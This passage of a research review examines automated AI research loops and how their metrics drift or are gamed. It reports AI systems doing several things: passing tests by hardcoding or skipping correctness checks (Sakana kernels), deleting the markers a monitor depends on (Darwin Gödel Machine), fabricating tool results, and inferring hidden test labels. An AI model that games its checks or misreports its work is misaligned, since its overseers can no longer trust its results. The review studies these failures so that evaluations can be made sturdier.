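2. It had three hours, $100 for its own reasoning, and another $100 for trying out questions on the models.
3. It handed in at least 100 questions with grading code and fixed weights, and could not change them afterwards.
4. A separate program ran the test on 13 candidate models, nine of which the agent had not had access to. The researchers compared the results with all 14 targets, including eight whose scores the agent had never seen.

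The program could spend at most $120 on each test. The test built by Claude Fable 5 reached that limit after producing 20 of its 39 scores, so the main results cover the other eight agents.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues measured agreement with the targets in two ways. Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs of models that the new test puts in the same order as the target, with a tie counting as half. Concordance also requires the scores themselves to match:

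concordance = 100 × 2·Cov(x, y) ÷ (Var(x) + Var(y) + (x̄ − ȳ)²),

where x stands for the new test's scores and y for the target's. It reaches 100 only if the two sets of scores are identical. It falls if the new test is too easy or too hard on average, or if it spreads the models too widely or too narrowly. Here are two invented tests of four models:

| | Target | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
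| Model A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Model B | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Model C | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Model D | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Pairwise agreement | | 100% | 83% |
| Concordance | | 40 | 80 |

Test 1 orders all six pairs of models correctly, but its scores are too low and too close together. Test 2 swaps the top two models but otherwise gives the right numbers. A research loop would usually do better with test 1, because it only has to pick the better version. Someone who wants to use the test to estimate scores on the more resource-intensive evaluation would prefer test 2.

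### How the agents' tests did

The best test, built by Grok 4.7, ordered 74.9% of pairs of models as the targets do, and Kimi K3's ordered 74.6%. Guessing would get 50%. The highest possible score was 91.2%, because targets in the same domain rank some models in different orders.

For comparison, Zhang, Xu and colleagues made a test of 120 public questions, 40 per domain. "Random120" is less random than its name. People picked 16 sources, screened 21,083 questions, decided how many to take from each source and adapted the graders, and only the draw within each source was random. But nobody fitted it to the target scores. One candidate did not finish it, so the fair comparison uses the other 12:

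| Builder of the test | Pairwise agreement (%) | Concordance |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 76.1 | 22.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.2 | 17.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 69.1 | 21.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.5 | 20.5 |
| People, with a random draw | 68.3 | 13.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 65.0 | 14.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.8 | 20.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.5 | 10.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.6 | 17.1 |

Seven of the eight agents beat the human-designed sample on concordance, but only four beat it on ordering, two of them by less than a point. The other two had a clear lead on ordering, but each built only one test, and a second attempt by the same agent might have produced quite a different result.

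All the concordance scores are low, partly because the targets differ so much. The same six models average 0.75% on the coding benchmark ProgramBench and 87.6% on SWE-bench Multilingual, another coding benchmark. An agent had to give each model a single coding score, which could not be close to the model's results on both.

Fable 5.1's test matched the visible targets best, with a concordance of 23.4, but came fourth on the hidden ones, where Grok 4.7's led with 26.1. On ordering, Grok 4.7 led on the visible targets and Kimi K3 on the hidden ones. With so few targets, some changes in rank would happen by chance. The human-designed sample provides a baseline because nobody had fitted it to either group of targets. Its concordance was 6.7 points higher on the hidden targets than on the visible ones, so the hidden targets were apparently easier to match. The agents' tests gained only 2.4 points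 on average, which suggests that the agents had fitted them slightly to the visible scores. Ordering shows no such sign, since the human-designed sample and the agents' tests both gained between two and three points.

### Weights fitted to three models

Grok 4.7's test produced the best ordering, which makes its flaw easy to miss. The agent wrote short questions that a program could grade, and running them on all the candidates cost $8.63. Fable 5.1's test had about as many questions but cost $109.41, nearly a third of it for grading by a language model.

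Grok 4.7 then had to decide how much each question should count. It sorted the questions by which of three trial models had answered them correctly, then searched for weights that reproduced the models' ranking on the visible targets and the gaps between their scores. The models had similar scores on GDPval, the visible co-work benchmark, so the agent put most of the weight on questions that all three had answered correctly and used the rest to create small differences. Six of the 20 co-work questions ended up with 93.9% of the weight. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra all scored 100% on this part of the test, but between 70% and 82% on Fable 5.1's test.

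Zhang, Xu and colleagues recalculated the scores from the same answers with equal weights. Concordance on co-work rose from 25.8 to 50.8, and overall concordance rose from 22.2 to 37.0, well above that of any test an agent had submitted. Pairwise agreement hardly changed. The questions were good, but the agent had made the score worse by tuning the weights. This is a kind of validation overfitting in which the agent overfitted the metric, because it had 20 weights to adjust and only a few models to fit them to.

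Other agents made different mistakes. DeepSeek V4 Pro tended toward questions whose answers were easy to check, and some questions gave the answer away. One asked for a count of letters and included the required output. Most models scored near the maximum on its coding and co-work questions, so the test barely distinguished them.

GPT-6 Astra's eight spreadsheet tasks were very useful, since removing them would have cut its co-work concordance by 32 points. But in 46 of 96 attempts, the model being tested ran out of tokens before giving a final answer. The tasks may therefore have separated the models partly by how few tokens they used, and that difference could stop tracking the targets if the token limit changed.

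The agents found some of their own errors. In a trial run, GPT-6 Astra noticed that a model had lost a point for leaving out a figure the question never asked for, and corrected the question. It also loosened a grading rule that accepted only one design for an open-ended problem.

### Agreement with existing benchmarks

EvalResearchBench scores a test by how well it agrees with benchmarks that people have already built. This makes the results easy to check, but it leaves out fields with no benchmark, where an agent-built test would be most valuable. In those fields, an agent would have no reference scores to compare its trial runs with, and nobody could calculate the test's pairwise agreement afterwards. A test would also score poorly if it measured something important that the 14 targets miss.

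The 13 candidates range from small open models to GPT-6 Astra, so many of the pairs differ widely in ability. A research loop usually compares a system with a slightly altered copy of itself. An evaluator that ranks one pair in four in the wrong order among such different models would probably do worse on near-identical ones.

### AutoTavern

A test that agents build is easier to trust if they keep checking it against the real task. *Build, Don't Play* (Ma and Wang, 2026) describes AutoTavern, a team of language-model agents that spent 20 days developing a program to play Hearthstone Battlegrounds, an online card game in which eight players compete until one is left. Real games are slow, so the agents built a simulator, opponents for it, and "exams", which are sets of simulated games that score each new version of the program.

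Ma and Wang want to improve the player's average finishing place in real games, but from hour to hour the agents can only improve its result in the simulator. Ma and Wang use the term "proxy drift" for the case where the simulated result improves and the real one does not, because the player exploits errors in the simulator or the opponents. Metric drift is a separate danger in this project. The agents keep repairing the simulator and adjusting the exams, so win rates from different weeks may not be comparable.

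The agents work under rules that address both problems. They compare versions only on the same build of the simulator and over several random seeds, and they release a version only after retesting it on seeds that were not used to choose it. Released versions then play ranked games against people, and the agents replay those games in the simulator to find where the simulator differs from the real game. Real games led to 184 fixes. Of these, 73 addressed cases where the simulator and the program connected to the real game described the same situation differently, 46 corrected rules or card data, and 14 readjusted the opponents and exams.

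Ma and Wang report several errors that the simulated scores alone had not revealed:

- A method that looked ahead by playing out copies of the current game seemed to raise the rate of first places by 23.6 points. The copies included the state of the random-number generator, so the player was seeing the actual future. With new random numbers, the gain was −0.65 ± 1.14 points.
- The best of many saved versions gained 1.2 to 2.1 points on the seeds used to select it and lost 0.7 on new ones.
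- The tenth version came first in 24.2% of exam games, almost twice as often as the ninth. In real games its rating fell from 8,968 to 7,658 within 32 games. Connection and control failures affected 18 of those games, but the agents also found a weakness in the early and middle game that the exam had hidden.
- In real games the player sometimes sold all its pieces in one turn, which it rarely did in simulation. One of its inputs had a different meaning in the two programs.
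- At one point the exam matched real results only because two errors cancelled out. The late opponents were too strong, and the simulator exaggerated how fast the player's own pieces grew.

New random numbers exposed the first two errors without a real game. The falling rating and the strange selling appeared only because the player met real opponents. The cancelling errors show a weakness in the method itself, because an exam can match reality on one number and still be wrong.

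At the end, Ma and Wang rescored all 23 versions on a single build and a single exam, which removed metric drift from the comparison. The first-place rate rose from 1.9% to 41.5%, and the average finishing place improved from 3.40 to 2.33. In 46 real games without technical failures, the last five versions had an average finishing place of 2.37 and came first 32.6% of the time. These results agree well with the exam scores, but some of the agreement arises because the agents had adjusted the opponents to resemble those in earlier real games.

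The player's rating rose from 6,000 to about 15,000, which put it among the top 100 on its server. Ma and Wang also say that it does better than the ten highest-rated players. They base this on its last 20 entries on a public leaderboard, where its average place was 1.60 and it came first in 80% of entries, against 2.34 and 59% for the ten. But the leaderboard estimates places from changes in rating, and one entry can cover several games, so two decent results might be recorded as one first place. The team's own records show that the last versions finished first in a third of games. The rating is safer evidence, and still impressive. People were also more involved than the word "autonomous" suggests. One person typed 418 messages during the project, about 6% of which corrected an agent.

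### When the grader learns too

AutoTavern could always go back to the real game for a final score. Tasks such as writing a helpful answer have no such score, so many loops use a language model as the grader. In 2024, self-rewarding language models used the same model to write the answers and grade them. The model writes several answers to a prompt and grades each one. The answers with the highest and lowest grades become training examples of what to do and what to avoid, and the retrained model answers and grades in the next round.

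Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) warn in *J-Zero* that training a model on its own grades can reinforce the grader's biases. A model with a slight preference for long answers would teach itself to write longer ones, and its grades would go up. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), attempts to build a reliable grader from purely self-generated rewards often fail without some outside human judgements.

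Self-grading also makes progress hard to read, because each round's score comes from a different grader. Suppose a model gives its own answers an average of 60 in one round and 70 in the next. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) recommends saving every version and grading the old answers with the new grader and the new answers with the old one. The result might look like this:

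| | Graded by version 1 | Graded by version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from version 1 | 60 | 68 |
| Answers from version 2 | 62 | 70 |

The loop would report a gain of ten points, but scoring both sets of answers with the same grader, whichever version is used, gives a gain of only two. The other eight points are metric drift, because version 2 grades more generously. The table does not show which grader is closer to the truth, or whether both share a bias. Checking that requires fixed reference tasks whose correct grades come from outside the loop.

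### Why freezing the grader is not enough

Keeping the grader fixed does not prevent drift. *PromptOps* (2026) describes how a grader that agreed well with people can stop doing so because users start asking for different things. The loop also changes the answers the grader has to score. In *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), a grader improved more when it trained on the current system's answers, while further training on the old system's answers could make it worse. A fixed grader is also of little use once the system has learned every distinction the grader can make.

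J-Zero retrains its grader in every round without training it on its own verdicts. One model writes difficult tasks, a second answers them, and the grader learns from pairs of answers where the researchers have a reason to expect one to be better. For instance, they expect the model trained to answer tasks to do better than the model trained only to write them, and an answer assembled from solutions to smaller parts of a task to beat one written in a single attempt. These are assumptions about averages, so they will be wrong for some pairs, and an assembled answer may be longer rather than better.

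The grader's scores therefore can't show whether the method worked. Chu and colleagues tested the answering model on 14 benchmarks, 11 of which have objectively correct answers, so a more generous grader could not have raised the scores on those. On these 11, J-Zero beat the rival methods by an average of 4.2 points. The answering model kept improving for at least ten rounds, while the rival methods got worse after two. A version with a frozen grader did worse overall, and Chu and colleagues attribute the lasting improvement mainly to retraining the grader.

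*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) builds a fixed reference into the rule for choosing new graders:

grader's score = ½ × accuracy on good items + ¼ × accuracy on ordinary bad items + ¼ × share of adversarial items rejected

The good and ordinary bad items are fixed, so replacing the adversarial items can move the score by at most 0.25. According to the paper, graders can still drift if the fixed items are few, noisy or biased. Fixed items without these flaws keep the grader accurate but also tie it to the kind of judgement they contain.

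### What fixed tasks can reveal

A fixed reference is useful even when the grader has not changed. Batjargal and Tomuro (2026), in *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, trained one small model both to write programs and to compare and repair them. The reward for writing programs came from ordinary tests throughout. Between the first round and the sixth, the pass rate on training problems rose from 59.3% to 69.6%. On HumanEval, a separate set of 164 programming problems, it fell from 79.9% to 77.4%. The untrained model had scored 79.6%. The drop below that starting score is about four problems in a single run, so it is weak evidence of harm. The lack of improvement is more informative, because anyone who looked only at the training score would have expected HumanEval performance to improve.

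*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that a loop can make an agent worse this way even without bad luck or any attempt to cheat. The loop's score counts the tasks an agent solves within a time limit, but the true aim is to solve them at all. Suppose an agent can solve ten tasks, four of them in time. The next version can solve nine, five of them in time, and the version after that can solve eight, six of them in time. The loop accepts each change because the score rises, even though the agent can solve fewer tasks. Occasionally scoring the agent with a much longer limit would reveal the loss. Autoresearch is vulnerable to the same problem because its training runs last five minutes, and Karpathy's test on a larger model was a check of this kind.

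### What Hyperagents may change

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lets a system rewrite more of itself than most work does. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits the program, including the meta agent's own code. The system may change its prompts, tools, memory, error handling and the way it calls a language model, but not the evaluator, the tasks, the underlying language model or the number of rounds. In the main experiments it also can't change the rule that decides which earlier version to build on. The test tasks are held out until the end. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues chose these limits for safety, to prevent gaming of the evaluation, and to keep runs comparable.

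The gains are fairly easy to interpret because the measurement stayed the same. When the task was to predict whether conferences had accepted a paper, the median score of five runs on unseen papers rose from 0 to 71%. An existing AI reviewer scored 63%. The starting score exaggerates the improvement, since the first version failed only because its answers were in the wrong format.

The hyperagents also built their own measuring tools. One added a record of scores across versions and a check for one-sided predictions. The check flagged a version that accepted 99% of papers and was right 49% of the time. After a correction, accuracy rose to 63%. These tools helped the system decide what to try next but did not affect its official score.

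In another experiment, the system improved an existing automatic grader for solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. The grader's agreement with human experts rose from 67% to 70% on 100 unseen solutions, and from 56.1% to 60.1% on the whole benchmark. An agent-built grader is much less worrying when people have already graded the same solutions and the agent can't alter their grades.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also let the system change the rule for choosing which version to build on. Starting from random choice, it invented more elaborate rules and averaged 0.491 on two tasks, compared with 0.428 for random choice throughout and 0.532 for the researchers' own rule. With five runs each, none of the differences was statistically significant. The evaluator stayed fixed in this experiment too. The researchers suspect that fixed tasks and scoring may be why progress levels off after a few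 hundred rounds, and they suggest letting future versions change both. They would then need some other fixed test to tell whether a higher score meant a better system.

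## Case reports from engineering and product teams

A company that runs a research loop on its own product seldom has a ready-made test of what it wants. It has to pick a measure that a program can calculate, and it often discovers the measure's flaws only when somebody looks closely at what the loop has built. Several teams have published accounts of this happening to them.

### Amazon's book recommendations

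Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, describe twelve weeks of running Karpathy's loop on Amazon's book recommendations. They ran more than 220 experiments on two separate systems:

- *System A* turns each book into a list of 128 numbers, called an embedding, so that books with the same buyers end up close together. The agent rewrites the whole training script, and one experiment takes 9 to 19 hours on several graphics processors.
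- *System B* sorts books into a hierarchy of clusters. The agent changes only the settings and the network's architecture, and one experiment takes 6 to 52 minutes on a single processor.

In both systems, the agent could read the evaluator's output but not change its code, so evaluator tampering did not contribute to the failures.

System B gives each book a sequence of codes. Books that share the first code form a broad cluster, those that share the first two form a narrower one, and so on. The main metric was

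weighted coherence = 0.5 × L1 + 0.3 × L2 + 0.2 × L3,

where L1, L2 and L3 are the average similarity between the embeddings of books in the same cluster at the first three levels. The top level counts most because it matters most for browsing.

Splitting clusters can raise the metric even though the books stay the same. If two cookbooks have a similarity of 0.9, two thrillers also have a similarity of 0.9, and each cookbook has a similarity of 0.3 to each thriller, then a single cluster of all four books has an average similarity over its six pairs of (2 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.3)/6 = 0.5. Splitting it into a cookbook cluster and a thriller cluster raises the average to 0.9. That split is sensible, but the formula does not penalise further splitting, even if it makes the clusters too small to browse.

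The agent found that it could raise weighted coherence just by increasing the number of available codes. At the deeper levels, this left clusters containing a single book, which made the hierarchy unusable. Chandran and colleagues then restricted the number of levels and added a measure of how usable the clusters were. They also constrained genre purity, a rough measure of how far a cluster keeps to one genre.

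None of the 15 runs met the targets for coherence, genre purity and median cluster size at the same time. Chandran and colleagues conclude that the goals inherently conflict, and a person then designed an extra processing step outside the model. Fifteen runs with one agent and one type of model can't prove an inherent conflict, especially as the genre constraint was only added in the second of four phases. But it was reasonable to stop tuning after more than 150 experiments.

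| Stage | What changed | Best weighted coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Random clusters | | 0.26 |
| Hand-tuned system | Two or three days of engineering | 0.348 |
| Phase 1 | The agent explored architectures | 0.691 |
| Phase 2 | People added more data and the genre constraint | 0.692 |
| Phase 3 | People switched to embeddings of the books' content | 0.633 |
| Phase 4 | People combined content with customer behaviour | 0.735 |

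The paper presents the final score as a 2.1-fold gain, but it is unclear how much the clusters improved. The agent's discoveries in phase 1 included a larger set of codes, which is also the loophole. People also changed the embeddings twice. If the metric used the new embeddings to judge similarity, some of the fall in phase 3 and the rise in phase 4 was metric drift. The paper doesn't say whether the metric used the same embeddings throughout.

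### An agent that never questioned its metric

Chandran and colleagues call the wider problem "metric fixation". In their view, the agent optimises whatever metric it is given without checking whether the metric is right or the targets are feasible. They tried reporting several metrics, explaining in the instructions why each one mattered, and having people review the results between runs, but these steps helped the people more than the agent.

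They accept that the setup is partly responsible, since the agent could change the training but not the evaluation. It would have been more telling if they had asked the agent to criticise the metric and it had found nothing wrong. They also say System A can't suffer from metric fixation because it has only one target, but a single metric can also be the wrong one, and the mistake is harder to notice without a second metric to compare it with.

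System A is also a partial counterexample. While testing an unrelated change, its agent found that about 83% of the books had no recorded link to other purchases and therefore no embedding. It designed a way to place those books using their text, which increased coverage of the catalogue 5.8-fold. Nobody had set coverage as a goal, and the change did not improve the official score. The agent was able to detect the gap because its instructions happened to include statistics about the data.

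System A's official score was Recall@6. For each book a customer bought, the program finds the six nearest books and checks whether they include the customer's next purchase. Four weeks of manual engineering had reached 3.79%. The loop's best model reached 6.90%, which is 1.82 times as high.

That figure comes from the best of 11 evaluation dates. The average across all 11 was 6.18%, a 1.63-fold rise. That is still a large gain, and it is the safer number to use. The best date was about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, while the highest of 11 random draws would typically be about 1.6 above. One possible reason is that the loop had used that date to choose the model, but the paper doesn't report which date the search used.

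Neither metric has been checked against customers' behaviour, although trials have begun. Recall@6 rewards a system for listing the book a customer went on to buy, even if the customer would have found it anyway. Chandran and colleagues estimate that the loops saved about eight weeks of engineering, but that figure includes failed and repeated experiments. For example, the agent tried training for 100 epochs at least six times, although its instructions listed this as a cause of overfitting and ruled out trying it again.

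### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that writes kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's language for programming its graphics processors. Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *The AI CUDA Engineer*, started with 250 operations from the public benchmark KernelBench. The system translated each one from PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks, into a kernel, then repeatedly modified and combined the fastest versions.

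Sakana AI claimed that its kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch (Halfacree, 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*). Lange and colleagues listed speed-ups of up to 381 times on their results page, but the median was only 1.34 across all 250 tasks and 1.52 across the 186 on which the system at least matched PyTorch. The headline claim therefore relied on the most extreme results, where measurement errors are most likely to occur, because a search for the fastest kernel also finds any kernel that only appears fast.

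A Twitter user, main_horse, tested some of the published kernels and found that the system had got around the evaluation. A memory flaw in the scoring code let some kernels avoid the correctness check. Lange and colleagues added this to their report and said it affected "a small percentage of cases". Halfacree quotes a statement from a few days after the launch in which the company referred to "a number of cases" and other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. The company apologised and promised a revised paper.

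Sakana AI had taken some care. It had already caught the system reusing PyTorch's own results, and had inspected the top kernels and tested them on a range of inputs. It also knew that METR had removed unsuitable tasks from KernelBench, but it kept every task so that its results would be comparable with the benchmark's.

### The correction

In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a newer version of the system on 200 of the tasks. The average speed-up was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times when they left out the tasks they considered compromised. These are averages for a newer system, so they don't directly correct the median from February.

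They flagged almost 90 of the 200 tasks, most of them because the PyTorch version was needlessly slow. Two examples show how different the problems were:

- One task multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal. The PyTorch version doesn't exploit the zeros. A kernel that just multiplies each row by one number ran 51 times faster. Its answer is right for any input, but the comparison says little about skill in writing kernels.
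- Another task applies softmax, which turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1, to lists with only one number. The result is always 1, so a kernel can write in the answer and ignore the input. This one ran 124 times faster.

Neither kernel had to interfere with the scoring code, so fixing the memory flaw would not have changed either result. The revised benchmark therefore needed better tasks as well as a safer evaluator. It tests kernels from several starting states and on several kinds of input, and it includes the calculations needed for training.

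The new tests also exposed a milder problem. The search had measured speed on one input size per task, and the kernels for two simple operations lost some of their advantage on other sizes. The kernel for a block of an image classifier kept its advantage.

Faulty results can also spread to other people's work. Sakana AI released about 30,000 kernels, partly so that others could train models on them, and counted some 17,000 as correct. A year later, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) used this archive for comparison on 59 problems. The kernels for each problem first had to be reviewed, starting with the fastest, until one was found that neither gamed the test nor merely called PyTorch.

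KernelBench's creators have since tightened their tests. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists the common ways of gaming the benchmark. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), agents may edit only the kernel, while the tests, data and reference versions stay fixed.

Automated kernel writing has improved much. *CUDA Agent* (2026) reports correct kernels for 98.8% of tasks, and a 2.8-fold speed-up over PyTorch's compiler on tasks that combine several operations. A large speed-up is therefore no longer suspicious in itself, so teams have to check how the kernel achieved it.

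### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are not feasible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with benchmark scores. The system is a coding agent that edits its own tools and working methods. It keeps an archive of earlier versions and can branch from any of them, including weak ones. The underlying language model, the benchmarks and the rule for choosing a parent stay fixed.

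They ran it for 80 rounds on each of two programming benchmarks, SWE-bench and Polyglot:

| Test | Starting agent (%) | Best agent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench tasks used in the search | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search | 14.0 | 38.0 |
| All Polyglot tasks | 14.2 | 30.7 |
| Agent developed on SWE-bench, tested on Polyglot | 14.2 | 28.9 |
| Agent developed on Polyglot, tested on SWE-bench | 20.0 | 24.5 |

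The gain shrank from 24 points to 16.5 on the full Polyglot benchmark. Some shrinkage is normal when the winner is chosen by its score on 50 tasks, where the standard error is about 7 points. The remaining gain is still real progress.

Testing each agent on the benchmark it wasn't developed on gives even better evidence, because the search never used those tasks. The agent developed on SWE-bench did almost as well on Polyglot as the agent developed on Polyglot. The Polyglot agent's gain on SWE-bench was 4.5 points, or about nine tasks in 200, which could be chance. Only the first result is strong evidence of general skill, though Zhang, Hu and colleagues treat both as signs of it.

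In a separate experiment, the researchers asked the system to fix a fault in its own behaviour. When its working record grew long, the language model sometimes wrote an imaginary command and result instead of using a tool. For example, it might report that tests had passed when it had never run them. The researchers added markers to genuine tool use so that a checking program could recognise the imitations, and they scored each version of the agent from 0 to 2.

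After 150 rounds, one version had partly solved the problem and scored 1.67. Another scored a perfect 2.0 without fixing the fault. The technology news site The Decoder explains that the system had removed the markers that the check relied on. A loop that delivered its highest-scoring version would have chosen the one that left the fault in place.

The researchers had hidden the checking program from the agent. They report that gaming was more frequent when they left it visible, though they give no counts. Hiding it was not enough here, because the agent could still edit the code that produced the evidence. Independent measurement has to cover the raw records as well as the program that scores them.

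### Loopholes in mathematical scoring

AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, uses language models to repeatedly rewrite a program and an automatic evaluator to score each version. Mathematicians have used it to search for objects with unusual properties. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports a "cheating phenomenon" even in mathematics, where the system exploited flaws in how the researchers had set up the problem. Some evaluators relied on unreliable judgements from cheap language models. Others checked a condition at only a limited number of points when it had to hold everywhere.

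Suppose a function has to be positive between 0 and 1, and the evaluator checks it at 1,001 evenly spaced points. The search can find a function that is positive at all of them but dips below zero in between. Checking more points makes the dips narrower but doesn't rule them out.

With a bound on how fast the function can change, the evaluator can rule out negative values between the checked points. If the slope is never steeper than L and the points are a distance h apart, every location is within h/2 of a checked point, so the function can fall by at most L × h/2 from its value there. The evaluator should therefore require a value above L × h/2 at every checked point. For a slope of at most 10 and points 0.001 apart, the threshold is 0.005. This stricter test can't accept an invalid function, though it may reject some valid ones.

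*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* proposes more careful verifier design as the general remedy and treats it as a key part of finding new results. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) likewise makes designing the verifier the mathematician's job. In its introductory example, a program proposes the centres of circles, and a fixed checker rejects malformed answers and calculates the radius. If the checker is right, the resulting arrangement is valid even if the program is strange or relies on a hard-coded pattern.

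### Exact checks and proxy scores

Hard-coding an answer was cheating in the Quran recitation study but is harmless in the circle problem. In the first case the team wanted a program that would work on new recordings, and in the second it wants the answer itself. An exact check can establish that an answer is valid, though some questions remain open even then:

| Task | What a good score establishes | What it leaves open |
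|---|---|---|
| Arranging circles | This arrangement is valid and has this radius | Whether a better arrangement exists |
| Proving a theorem in a proof checker | The formal statement is true | Whether it says what the mathematician meant |
| Speeding up a kernel | It gave the right answers and ran faster in these tests | Other inputs and other machines |
| Improving a coding agent | It solved these tasks | Its ability on other tasks |
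| Clustering books | Books in a cluster have similar embeddings | Whether customers can browse the result |

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) makes a similar distinction between fields that have a reliable evaluator, which gives strong grounds for accepting a result, and fields that don't. It places code, benchmarks, proofs and algorithms in the first group. The kernel cases suggest that including code and benchmarks is too generous. A program can check a kernel's answers on any number of inputs without showing that it is correct on all of them, and whether the kernel counts as fast depends on what the team compares it with.

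An exact check can also become a proxy score when the question extends beyond the cases checked. AlphaEvolve may find a good construction for every case in a test set, and the checker can confirm each one, but this does not prove a theorem about all cases. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* leaves that proof to human argument.

### Which failures get reported

Poolside, a company that trains coding models, found one Monday that a training run's score on the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro had jumped by 20% over the weekend. At about 64%, the model would have topped the public leaderboard. The team grew suspicious because other benchmarks showed no such jump, according to *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* by Adams, Patankar and Martin. The test environments still contained the projects' version history, where a model could look up the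 solution.

A single case like this shows how a failure works, often in enough detail for other teams to check their own systems, but not how common it is. Amazon's paper does give the number of runs, but they all come from one company's book recommendations. The researchers were also presenting a remedy, which gave them a reason to look for the failures it addresses. Measuring how often a failure occurs takes a planned set of runs, as in the experiments on tampering.

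The published cases probably overrepresent spectacular failures. People are more likely to check a 100-fold speed-up or a sudden first place on a leaderboard than an exploit that makes a kernel 10% faster, which would look like ordinary engineering.

These case reports also overrepresent teams that publish their work. An outsider could find the flaw in Sakana AI's evaluation because the company had released the kernels. When a company uses an automated research loop internally, outsiders usually have nothing to test, and the company has little reason to announce a mistake that only its staff could find.

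Errors that lower a score are the least likely to be noticed. In one run of Amazon's System B, the evaluator timed out on 11 experiments in a row because the agent had increased the amount of data to process. The scores were missing entirely, so a person noticed and stepped in. If the evaluator had instead returned scores that were slightly too low, the loop would have discarded the changes as failures, and nobody would have had reason to recheck them.

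## Case reports from automated alignment research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, for instance by being honest. Progress is harder to measure here than in kernel writing, because there is no exact test of honesty. A benchmark can check whether a model under pressure from a user denies a fact it knows, but a model that lied only when nobody could catch it would pass.

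*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, UK AISI, 2026) describes the general problem. Researchers can't safely test a powerful model by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so they rely on proxy metrics, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then judge what the results imply for the model they care about. Bowkis and colleagues argue that people often get such judgements wrong, and that agents trained on human approval will tend to make the mistakes reviewers miss. In most fields later experiments would expose the error, but here the first sign could be a dangerous model already in use. The paper gives reasons to expect such errors but does not measure how often they happen.

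Anthropic has started with the parts of alignment research that produce a number an agent can try to raise.

### Weak-to-strong training

The first project, the subject of Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), concerns weak-to-strong training, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. This stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The idea comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), and *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) lists the steps:

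1. Train a small model on correct labels. Its test accuracy is the weak performance.
2. Let the small model label new examples, mistakes included, and train a large model on those labels. The large model's accuracy is the weak-to-strong performance.
3. Train the large model on correct labels instead. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling.

Performance gap recovered, or PGR, is then

PGR = (weak-to-strong performance − weak performance) ÷ (strong ceiling − weak performance).

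If the small model scores 60%, and the large model scores 80% when trained on correct labels but 66% when trained on the small model's labels, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 6/20 = 0.3. A PGR of 0 means the large model does no better than the small one, and 1 means it does as well as it would with correct labels. Here, each percentage point of the large model's accuracy changes PGR by 0.05, so a small error in measuring that accuracy causes an error five times as large in PGR.

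Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave the problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Each agent worked in its own sandbox but shared findings and code with the others. The researchers removed the correct labels for both training and test data from the sandboxes. But an agent could send its predictions to a remote program as often as it liked and get back the PGR, so the test set was in effect a validation set, as Wen and colleagues accept.

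Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. The lead is too large to be luck, but 0.97 is the best of many scores on the same test set, so it is probably somewhat too high. The comparison also favours the agents, who could invent new methods and had far more working hours.

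### How the agents gamed the score

Wen and colleagues had tried to make the tasks hard to game. The agents still found several ways to raise PGR that had nothing to do with learning from a weak teacher:

- They exploited patterns in the data. On a task about checking mathematical answers, the most common answer to a problem was often the right one. On a task about checking programs, an agent worked out which solutions came from the same language model and which of those models were more reliable.
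- They tried many random seeds, kept the model with the best test score, and used it to train the next one.
- They inferred some of the hidden labels from the way the score responded to changes in their predictions.
- They ran the programs they were supposed to judge. This is a sensible way to check a program, but it bypasses both the teacher and the student.

None of the researchers had predicted these methods, and the agents found new ones after each repair. The shortcuts in the mathematics and programming data also worked on the second test sets, which had different or harder problems but contained the same patterns. A test on new examples can therefore miss a flaw that the old and new data share. Wen and colleagues searched using only the chat task, because it was the hardest to game, and kept the other two to check whether the methods transferred.

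### Why a limit on submissions did little

Wen and colleagues found that limiting how often agents could submit work for scoring suppressed gaming only when the limit was very strict, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of search. With any limit they considered practical, the agents used their submissions more carefully but still gamed the score in the same ways.

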